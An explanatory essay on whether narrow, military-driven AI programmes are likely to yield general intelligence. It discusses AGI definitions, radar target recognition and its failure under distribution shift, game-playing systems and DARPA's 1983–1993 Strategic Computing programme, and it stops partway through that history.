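# Whether narrow, military-driven AI programmes are likely to yield general human-like intelligence

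## Narrow AI, general intelligence and the ways one might lead to the other

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task or a small set of tasks, and that people must rebuild or retrain before it can do others. Much of the AI that armed forces have paid for is narrow, such as programs that pick out vehicles in aerial photographs, plan the movement of supplies or turn speech into text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Whether military spending on narrow systems is likely to produce AGI depends partly on what "produce" means, because a narrow programme could lead to AGI in several different ways.

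According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), a practical sign that a system is narrow is that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context or specification of its task changes slightly. Humans mostly adapt to such changes by themselves. A general-purpose model, which is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task on request, falls between narrow AI and AGI. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the familiar example. A general-purpose model need not count as AGI, since it may do thousands of things and still fail at some that most people manage.

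"Human-like" here refers to the breadth of what a machine can do, whether or not it works as a brain does or is conscious. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "levels of AGI", uses the same definition, partly because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness.

### How the field's aim narrowed

AI researchers began by aiming for general intelligence. When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, it meant machines that could think, learn and reason as people do (Voss and Jovanović, 2023, *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*). The early ambitious projects failed. In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream researchers turned to single-domain problems and special-purpose solutions, partly because the original problem had proved so hard, according to Wang's (2007) online introduction to the field, *Artificial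 General Intelligence*. Voss and Jovanović think this shift meant that the intelligence came from the programmer, who builds a clever solution to one problem into the program without making the program better equipped for the next.

The term AGI came later, and its first known use was in a 1997 article about military technologies by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He described AI systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The term did not spread from his article. In 2001 or 2002 (the participants' accounts differ), Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and other researchers chose the same words as the title of a book, without knowing of Gubrud's article. They wanted to return to AI's original goal. Wang writes that for many of them, AGI was simply the old "AI" with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on specific problems.

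### Why AGI has no agreed threshold

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar personal view. Neither gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and there was no standard one they could have used.

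"Human level" is hard to measure. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine the scores or what resources a machine may use. Proposed definitions make these choices differently. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Morris and colleagues require "competent AGI" to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They decline to specify how large "most" is, but expect a very high percentage, probably short of 100.

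*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This would make measurement more orderly, but researchers would still have to choose a threshold for "human-level". Beating the median adult in all ten faculties could qualify, as could reaching the 99th percentile in all ten, which is a much higher standard.

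Critics suspect that the vagueness is convenient for developers. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models. This is a good reason to distrust announcements about AGI, but a machine that does thousands of jobs is still different from one that does a single job.

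Others doubt that a single threshold makes sense, since AI abilities grow unevenly and a system may write expert code while failing at elementary physical reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reasonably replies that if AGI means expert performance on all tasks, unevenness only shows that machines have not yet reached that level on some of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human intelligence is not truly general either. Goertzel accepts this, and adds that no real system can have unlimited generality, because its time and computing power are limited.

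The lack of an agreed threshold for AGI matters less to the question of military programmes than one might fear, because one can still ask whether a programme widens the range of things that machines can do.

### Breadth, skill and autonomy

People often confuse three properties of AI systems. Breadth (or generality) is the range of tasks a system can do. Skill is how well it does them. Autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction or control.

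A pocket calculator has superhuman skill and almost no breadth, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, as Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, puts it. Autonomy varies separately again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated four systems on scales from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
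|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

These are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. The car can handle traffic without a driver, but it does nothing except drive. The chatbot responds only when a person types something, but it can help with translation, programming or advice. Morris and colleagues think that even a car that could drive itself under all conditions would still be narrow AI.

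Weapons can also have a great deal of autonomy with very little breadth. A loitering munition may circle over an area, detect a radar transmitter and dive on it without a person approving the attack, yet it cannot read a map legend or explain why the radar was there. Such autonomy has grave consequences, but a rise in the number of autonomous weapons is not by itself evidence of progress towards AGI. Conversely, an army could use a very general system only as an adviser, with a person approving every step.

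### Military work and narrow work

"Military-driven" describes who funds or wants a system, and "narrow" describes what the system can do. Neither implies the other. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow but had no military purpose, and a defence agency can fund research on general reasoning.

The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects that aimed at AGI, nine of them with identifiable military connections. Those connections mostly involved basic research, and sometimes tactical applications. Many of the academic projects had funding from military research agencies such as DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The survey found no major military effort to build AGI for strategic advantage. It is now old, and it relied on published information, so it could not have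 found a secret project. It still shows that military-funded projects can aim at general intelligence. Progress by such a project can be credited to military funding, but it is weak evidence about whether narrow work leads to general intelligence.

### Four systems as test cases

Generality means different things for an algorithm and for the trained system it produces. An algorithm is general to the extent that people can reuse it for many tasks, and a trained system to the extent that it can do many tasks without being rebuilt.

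A target recogniser, for example, might be a neural network that marks vehicles in drone footage. Its developers show it thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The procedure is fairly general, because it would produce a tumour detector if given labelled medical scans. But the trained recogniser can only sort images into the categories it learned, and each new category requires more labels and more training.

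Neither Deep Blue's algorithm nor the finished machine was general. Looking ahead through possible moves works for many games, but IBM's engineers built chess into the machine's chips and its method of scoring positions. Deep Blue could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess and, as Fitzgerald and colleagues remark, perhaps at a few basic tasks like multiplication, but at nothing else.

AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, looks similar from the outside, and Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman narrow AI. But it works differently, starting with only the rules of a game and improving by playing against itself. The same algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though each game needed its own training run and produced a separate network, so the network for chess cannot play Go. The algorithm is general, within the limits of board games with known rules,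 but each trained system is narrow.

Of the four, only the current language model is general-purpose once trained, and its training algorithm is widely reusable too. Yet its basic training also consists of a single task, predicting the next word, which makes it hard to divide systems neatly into narrow and general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because doing it well requires knowing a lot about the world. If he is right, a system's generality depends on how much its task requires it to learn, and training on a single task is no obstacle in itself. Finding vehicles in drone footage requires much less learning than predicting the next word.

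Such a model can safely be called general-purpose, but people still disagree about whether it amounts to AGI, which depends on the definition. In 2023 Goertzel called language models "closed-scope", meaning very broad but confined to the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet. GPT-6 Astra's results make the strong form of that claim harder to defend. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the test warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than a person but lacks a creative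 spark.

### The four routes

There are four ways in which a narrow programme might lead to general intelligence.

Extension means that the system itself takes on more and more tasks. Suppose the developers of a program that finds tanks in photographs add ships, then maps, then written reports, until it can do whatever an intelligence analyst does. This works only if there is enough transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. Without transfer, adding each task takes as much work as building a new system. Wang describes a research strategy of this kind, extending a core technique step by step, and notes that the difficulty is finding a core that is versatile enough to begin with.

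Combination means joining many narrow systems into one. An army might connect its speech transcriber, image recogniser and supply planner, hoping that the combined system can do things none of them can do alone. This approach is reasonable in principle. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, with its tools and modules, and point out that the human brain has modules too. Wang worries that parts based on different theories and techniques may not work together.

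In inheritance of methods, other people use a narrow system's techniques to build something broader, while the original system stays narrow. For example, engineers working on speech recognition used language models to choose between words that sound alike, and later researchers used the same idea of predicting words to build chatbots.

Deliberate pursuit happens when the sponsor changes the goal. A defence ministry that has bought a separate program for every job may decide to fund one general system. Sponsors can also shift from general goals to narrow ones. Voss and Jovanović describe a "Narrow AI trap", in which pressure for quick results pulls even projects that aim at AGI back towards work that can be demonstrated soon.

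Whether narrow AI leads to general intelligence can vary by route, because each route depends on different factors. Extension and combination are mostly technical, and researchers can test them directly by training a recogniser on something new or connecting two programs to see what they can do together. The evidence on inheritance is historical and may take decades to appear, often far from the original sponsor. A narrow programme will usually be one of several influences on a general system, so even a clear link between them leaves open whether the general system would have come anyway. Deliberate pursuit depends on budgets, rivalry and what commanders think they need, and the narrow work may contribute little to it beyond trained staff and a desire to go further. A target recogniser that never learns to do anything else is therefore strong evidence against extension but very weak evidence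 against inheritance.

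## Why a system built for one task does not extend itself to others

Extension is the most direct of the four routes, and whether it can happen depends on how engineers build narrow systems. Automatic target recognition is a useful example because researchers have worked on it for decades, both by coding knowledge into programs by hand and by training programs on examples.

Many target recognisers use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and so works at night and in any weather.

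### Hand-coded models of each vehicle

In the hand-coded approach, engineers describe each vehicle to the program. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) surveys several such methods. One uses the especially strong echoes that corners and flat plates send back. Engineers model the radar return from a vehicle as the sum of the echoes from a limited number of these points, each with a location, a strength, a length and a type of shape. The program estimates where the points are in a new image, pairs them with the points stored for each known vehicle, and names the vehicle that matches best. Since a tank looks different from each side, the program needs stored points for many views of every vehicle.

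Such a program can distinguish only the vehicles that someone has described to it. Engineers must build another set of stored views for each new vehicle. They would have to start again to add another job, such as reading road signs, because a theory of how metal plates reflect radar does not help with lettering. Expert systems, which reason with rules obtained from human specialists, have the same limitation.

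### How engineers make a learned recogniser

Learning from examples removes much of this manual work, but engineers still choose the input and the possible outputs. The input might be a square image 128 pixels wide, which the computer treats as a list of 16,384 numbers, and the outputs might be ten vehicle names. Before learning starts, the engineers also collect *n* images and label each image *x*ᵢ with its correct name *y*ᵢ.

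The recogniser itself is a function *f* containing adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. A loss function *L* measures how far the answer *f*(*x*ᵢ) is from the correct one. Training is a search for weights that make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report for the Pentagon by the scientific advisory group JASON, explains how neural networks are trained. The weights start as random numbers. The computer passes an image through the network layer by layer, compares the output with the label, and works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change to reduce it. It goes through the whole set of images this way many times, usually in small batches, until the error stops falling. Engineers then test the network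 on labelled images held back from training, and deploy it if the results are good enough. The weights usually stay fixed after that, so the recogniser learns nothing from the images of vehicles it processes in use.

The average covers only the *n* examples. Two networks could have the same error on those examples and disagree about every other image, and the formula would not favour the one that was right. In practice, networks often do well on new images that resemble the old ones, partly because of how engineers design the networks. But a good test score predicts good performance only if later images come from the same kind of source as the test images. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

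The outputs are fixed too. A network with ten outputs will not begin to plan routes or work out why a vehicle is there, however long it trains, because none of its outputs can represent a route or a reason, and its training does not reward producing one.

### New places and new angles

A system can perform much worse when its data differ even modestly from the data it was trained on. The standard test for radar recognition systems is MSTAR, a set of images of ten vehicles, mostly military, which DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory released in the late 1990s. Modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with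 10% for guessing. The ground in MSTAR images evidently contains clues to which vehicle is present. Learning to recognise the ground reduces the average error just as learning to recognise the tank does, so training may well produce a network that relies on both.

This becomes a problem when the scene changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger set of radar images, covering 40 types of vehicle in five scenes. When Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, it scored 96.8% on held-back images of those scenes and 22.8% on the other three. Blanking out the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, which means that the background had been misleading the network. But even then it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Another network, which had first learned from about 180,000 radar images, did no better on the new scenes, scoring 16.8%. (The ranking of the two networks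 depends on details of their training, as Shaya points out.)

Changing the viewing angle has a similar effect. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar pointed down at an angle 15° away from the nearest one in the training images, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Shaya used only 230 images per vehicle in these tests, and more data might have helped. But the vehicles and the task stayed the same, and a system that loses most of its accuracy when the radar points down more steeply is far from able to do a new kind of work.

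### An eleventh vehicle

Suppose that a recogniser trained on ten vehicles meets an eleventh, perhaps a new missile launcher. The last step in a typical network is a formula called softmax, which converts the ten raw scores *a*₁ to *a*₁₀ into numbers that behave like probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

Softmax converts raw scores into positive percentages that add up to 100%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the launcher's image scores 4 for the T-72 tank, 2.5 for the T-62 tank, 2 for the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and 0 for each of the other seven. Softmax turns these scores into 67%, 15%, 9% and about 1% each, so the operator sees a probable T-72. The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so if the launcher looked even less like any of the ten, and every score were 3 points lower, the operator would see the same percentages.

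This is a general property of ordinary classifiers, which, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, must assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. Researchers have tried to make them reject unfamiliar objects. The simplest way is to report "unknown" whenever the highest percentage falls below a threshold. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) examined this method with networks trained on five of the MSTAR vehicles, using the others as unknowns. The threshold separated known from unknown vehicles well in one case and much less well in another, so success with some unfamiliar vehicles does not guarantee success with others. Even a perfect version would only add the answer "none of these", without teaching the recogniser what a missile launcher is.

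Shaya found a related problem that armies are likely to meet, since their reference libraries have images of most vehicles from most angles, but with gaps. In this experiment, 30 vehicles had training images from two angles and ten had them from only one. Shaya then tested the network at the angle that the ten lacked. With the two angles 45° apart, the network identified those ten vehicles correctly only 9.0% of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 89.5% of their images. When none of the 40 vehicles had training images from the test angle, accuracy had been 22.4%. Teaching the network more about 30 vehicles had therefore made it worse at recognising the remaining ten, whereas a system that extended itself would have become better at recognising them.

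### What retraining saves

Engineers can add the launcher without starting from scratch. The lower layers of an image network detect simple features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for many kinds of image. JASON describes the usual shortcut of freezing these layers and retraining only the top ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has 25 million weights and that its last layer connects 2,000 features to the ten outputs. Adding an eleventh output brings that layer to about 22,000 weights, so retraining only that layer adjusts fewer than one in a thousand of the network's weights. The engineers might need 50 images of the launcher to do this, instead of the 300 they would need to train a new network.

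This transfer is real and is the best reason to take seriously the idea that a narrow system could extend to other tasks. But people did most of the work in this example. They noticed that the network didn't cover one vehicle, found and labelled the images, added the output and checked that the network still recognised the first ten. How much transfer helps also depends on how similar the tasks are. Features that help with one radar image will help with another but are of little use for scheduling supply convoys.

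Shaya tested, on a small scale, whether networks trained on more viewing angles do better at a new one. Networks trained on one, two or three angles, always with the same total number of images, scored on average 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3% at a new angle 15° away. The added variety did not help, although Shaya warns that this could change with much more data at every angle.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

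Target recognition is a fairly modest success, but more powerful narrow systems do not seem to extend themselves to other tasks either. The best-known are the systems that played games between 1997 and 2020. Their methods became much more general over that period, but the trained players did not.

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, examined about 200 million chess positions a second. JASON attributes the victory to a modest amount of chess expertise and an enormous amount of fast, blind search.

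This approach did not work for Go. The game has far more possible moves, and *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody could write down good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, learned to judge positions instead. Its neural networks were first trained on records of human games, then improved through reinforcement learning as the program played against itself. During a match, the networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program looked ahead from there.

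AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, was trained without human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network is then trained on the search's choices and the final result of each game, which improves the next round of search. The trained network replaced most of the searching that conventional programs do. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, yet it won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72.

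MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020, was given none of the rules except which moves were legal in the current position. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves well enough to plan with them, so DeepMind could use one algorithm for chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games.

Each trained network could still play only its own game. AlphaZero's Go network has 362 outputs for moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing, while its chess network has 4,672. The Go network has no output for a knight's move, just as the target recogniser has none for an eleventh vehicle. DeepMind also trained MuZero separately for each Atari game, so 57 games required 57 training runs. Engineers can train one network on many games, but a network that has mastered one game does not start learning others on its own. Engineers did reuse the algorithm from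 game to game, which is evidence that new systems can inherit methods from earlier ones, but not that a trained system extends itself to new tasks.

### A hurricane model that stayed with the weather

A more recent, civilian example is the model Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026, which predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and predicts how it will develop, step by step, for up to 15 days. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

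DeepMind's model has also done well in use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that from the start of the 2026 season to September 6, its five-day predictions of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30%, while its predictions of their strength were about as good as the official ones. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the outset. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, adds that it predicted the storm's strength less well than the Center's blend of models did.

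Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the company also uses its hurricane model to forecast everyday weather. Transfer is plausible here because the same atmosphere produces drizzle and hurricanes, and DeepMind trained the model on both. But even within forecasting, skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. Lowry describes a European AI model that predicted storms' paths very well in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. The model did not correct this by itself, and its developers added a fix in August 2026.

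DeepMind's model can do nothing except predict the weather. Forecasters at the Center study live observations from aircraft and satellites, decide which models to trust for a particular storm, and turn the forecast into warnings that people can act on. A more accurate model would make their work easier but would be no closer to doing it, because it would still be trained on weather data, which contain no decisions about whom to warn.

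### Could a hard enough task make a system general?

Alet says his team seeks out extreme weather because it is the most challenging problem, and that if they can solve it, "everything will follow". Agüera y Arcas's argument about predicting the next word similarly suggests, for intelligence as a whole, that if one task requires enough knowledge of the world, nobody would need to add others one by one.

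This objection is correct about some tasks, including next-word prediction on texts about every subject. JASON gives another example, which is to judge from a photograph whether anyone in the group around a street musician will put money in the musician's tip bag. No machine could discuss that question in 2017, but JASON thought that one might learn to, given data covering a wide enough range of human activities. In both cases the material covers much of human life, and the right answer often depends on motives, customs and physical causes. The task must also lack an easy shortcut, or the system may learn only the shortcut.

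A task can be very hard for people without requiring general intelligence. Soon after Deep Blue's victory, a *New York Times* article that JASON quotes predicted that a computer's defeat of a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat a champion 19 years later, and JASON observes that this took no breakthrough in general machine cognition. Go is a very deep game, but the board shows everything a player needs to know about the current game. To beat stronger opponents, a program has to learn more about Go, but it doesn't have to learn about anything else.

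Most military recognition tasks are closed in the same way. A target recogniser receives one kind of image and returns a name from a list. Its developers can make the task harder by adding similar vehicles, camouflage or bad weather, but the recogniser can improve at it by learning more about radar echoes, without learning why an army would move its vehicles at night. The blanked-out images show that a network can sometimes score well while learning even less than the task appears to require.

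JASON also considers the lack of large labelled data sets perhaps the biggest barrier to using deep learning for a particular application. *ATRNet-STAR* describes a data set that covers 40 types of vehicle and took nearly two years to build. A system cannot learn broad knowledge from examples that do not contain it, however hard its task is.

Autonomy does not make a military task broad. JASON considered several autonomous vehicles and weapons, including Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship for tracking quiet submarines, and concluded that they were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. JASON's general scepticism about AGI has held up poorly since large language models arrived, but this narrower judgement still seems right, because tracking submarines requires extensive knowledge of sonar and ships' movements but very little knowledge of most other things.

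Some military jobs are broad. An intelligence analyst may have to interpret a speech, a bank transfer and a satellite photograph, and a commander's adviser needs to know about politics, terrain and how frightened people tend to behave. A system that learned to do either job well, without shortcuts, would probably have to become quite general. But it would need training data as varied as the job, and a ministry that paid for such a system would be deliberately pursuing breadth from the start rather than extending a narrow system.

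## The Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research through its Strategic Computing programme, hoping to achieve machine intelligence. It tied the work to three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. The programme is the clearest historical test of whether military applications can lead AI research towards generality, because DARPA wanted both and wrote down in advance what it expected.

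*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of the programme. DARPA commissioned the two historians, but withdrew its funding before they had finished and never gave them complete access to its records. They relied on interviews and on papers that former employees had kept at home.

### The pyramid

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office and had worked on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, thought that several fields of computing were ready for rapid progress. He pictured the programme as a pyramid in which each layer would support the one above. In the final plan, the lowest layer was infrastructure, such as networks and machines for researchers. Next came faster chips, and then parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. These computers would run four kinds of AI: vision, speech recognition, natural language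 and expert systems. The applications came above the AI, one for each of the main armed services. The goal at the top was "a broad base of machine intelligence technology".

| Application | Service | Intended job | AI that DARPA hoped it would advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Drive 50 km across country, observe a target and report back | Vision, expert systems |
| Pilot's Associate | Air force | Monitor the aircraft, assess threats, revise the mission plan and respond to speech | Speech recognition, expert systems |
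| Battle management | Navy | Assess enemy forces, propose and simulate attacks, and explain its reasoning | Natural language, expert systems |

The layers depended heavily on each other. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, whereas the computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed parallel computers, which in turn needed better chips. DARPA was pursuing general machine intelligence, but it expected to achieve this by developing separate capabilities and combining them.

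### Kahn's dispute with Cooper

Kahn first proposed the programme in September 1982. He wanted researchers to build what he called generic applications, such as speech understanding and planning aids, which programmers could later adapt to almost any military or civilian job. He would not predict exactly which jobs, or when, because he argued that research explores the unknown, and that demanding its results in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out.

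Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, shared the goal but did not think Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted specific military products, with target dates and milestones. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery in 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, to rewrite the plan.

Conway's version, which DARPA issued that October, reversed Kahn's approach. Kahn had expected better chips to make better computers possible, which would run better AI, from which useful applications would emerge. In the new plan, the applications determined what the AI had to do, which in turn set the requirements for the computers and then the chips. Congress approved the programme within weeks.

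Roland and Shiman think that Kahn and Cooper never reconciled their views, and that the plan contained both. This caused a practical problem because Cooper's applications began at about the same time as the research that would make them possible. Their engineers had to start with technology they could already buy, since they could hardly design a vehicle around a breakthrough that nobody had made yet, and any result that researchers could promise by a certain date was probably a modest advance.

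### How an expert system works

All three applications needed expert systems, which were the most fashionable kind of AI in 1983 and had begun to make money. By the mid-1980s, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that it was saving $40 million a year by using XCON, an expert system that worked out how to configure the company's machines for each customer.

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base contains facts and if-then rules, which engineers usually collect by interviewing specialists. The inference engine is a program that applies the rules to a particular case. An invented system for pilots might have these three rules:

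1. If the pilot has selected the left fuel tank and its level is not falling, then the left fuel valve is stuck.
2. If the left fuel valve is stuck, then the fuel in the left tank is unusable.
3. If the fuel in the left tank is unusable and the right tank holds too little to get home, then advise landing at the nearest airfield.

Suppose the pilot has selected the left tank, the left tank's gauge is steady and the right tank is nearly empty. These facts meet the conditions of rule 1, so the inference engine "fires" the rule and adds the fact that the valve is stuck. This makes rule 2 fire, and its conclusion makes rule 3 fire. Engineers call this forward chaining. The engine can also chain backwards, starting from the question of whether to land early and working back through the rules that would answer it until it reaches something it can check, such as the fuel gauge. Either way, it can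 explain its advice by listing the rules it used.

But if the valve is working and the gauge has jammed, the system will send the pilot to the nearest airfield unnecessarily, because none of its three rules covers a jammed gauge. An engineer can add such a rule, but only after somebody has thought of the possibility. A mechanic who had never seen a jammed gauge might still suspect one, because mechanics know what gauges are and how things break.

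### One expert system for every job

The inference engine does not depend on the subject of the rules. Engineers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing disease, and were left with a "shell", EMYCIN, to which others could add rules about other subjects. DARPA hoped to build a much more powerful shell that could serve the vehicle, the pilots and the admirals. Roland and Shiman call it the "generic expert system". Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn, considered that phrase a contradiction in terms, because expertise is always in a particular subject.

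Even a perfect shell would have been general only in the way AlphaZero's algorithm is, because people would have had to give it new knowledge for each job.

The targets were very ambitious. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted several cooperating systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 a second, which was 15 times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed. DARPA thought this was realistic because expert systems had always been short of computing power, which the lower layers of the pyramid would now provide.

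The programme gave the main contracts to two start-up companies near Stanford University, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. IntelliCorp promised a single tool that could plan, reason about hypothetical situations, draw new conclusions from its stored knowledge and justify its results, among much else. Researchers had worked on all these abilities before, but nobody had combined them in one program. IntelliCorp added several of them to its existing product. But after its head of research, Richard Fikes, left in 1987, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the problem, and nobody made the parts fit together.

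Teknowledge delivered its tool, ABE, late and with fewer features than promised. Developers used it for some prototypes, including one for the navy, but Teknowledge never produced a version that would work in the applications themselves. The application teams had to write separate software for each job, which DARPA had hoped to avoid.

### Why faster computers did not help

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that computers reached and then far exceeded the programme's target speeds, but that this speed did not help expert systems.

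One reason is that people had to write the rules. MYCIN's first 475 rules took 20 person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Better tools could reduce this figure, and by 1983 they already had, but faster processors would only run existing rules more quickly.

Large sets of rules are also hard to control. An engineer can check by eye how three rules affect each other, but 30,000 rules form about 450 million pairs, any of which might interact in a way nobody intended. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's work for DARPA, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that these systems could grow and remain intelligible.

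Rules also need input. A rule for steering a vehicle around trees is useless until another program has found a tree in the camera's picture, and nobody knew how to write rules that would find trees reliably.

Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had a more basic objection. In an encyclopedia article that year, he argued that expert systems worked through "clever specialized programming" and had become useful by narrowing AI's original goals. He saw no general principle in them that a better shell could exploit, and he told both companies that their funding would end with their current contracts. His objection looks right in hindsight. XCON saved a lot of money because configuring computers is a limited task with rules that people can write down, but very few of those rules apply to other tasks.

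### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the land vehicle. The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, three metres high, with a video camera at the front and racks of computers inside. At its first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, it had to follow a fairly straight paved road for about a kilometre.

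The software worked in a cycle:

1. A vision program looked for the edges of the road in the camera's picture and calculated a line of points along the middle.
2. A reasoning program compared these points with earlier ones. If they seemed reliable, it used them to plot a path, and if not, it made an estimate from stored data.
3. A control program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and direction, then adjusted the engine, steering and brakes.

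The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It used vision for 870 metres, and DARPA allowed it to drive without it for up to a quarter of the distance.

Finding the road was much harder than anyone involved had expected. The vision program could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, but heavy vehicles kept tracking dirt onto the tarmac. In autumn the sun was lower and glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. Tree shadows and patches left by road repairs also caused trouble. The system might work one day and fail the next. A smaller vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because of their sharp edges.

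No single way of finding the road worked everywhere. The University of Maryland supplied a method that did well in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. The researchers replaced it with one that assumed the ground was flat, which was quick but failed on hills. Their next method could handle hills but not curves. Another could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, the only one of these faults that faster hardware could have fixed.

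The vehicle improved. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner to measure distances, and in the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, had it driving across open country, avoiding bushes and gullies on a route it had planned from a digital map. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road and steered around plastic dustbins. DARPA had planned for speeds of up to 60 km/h across country.

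### How demonstrations narrowed the work

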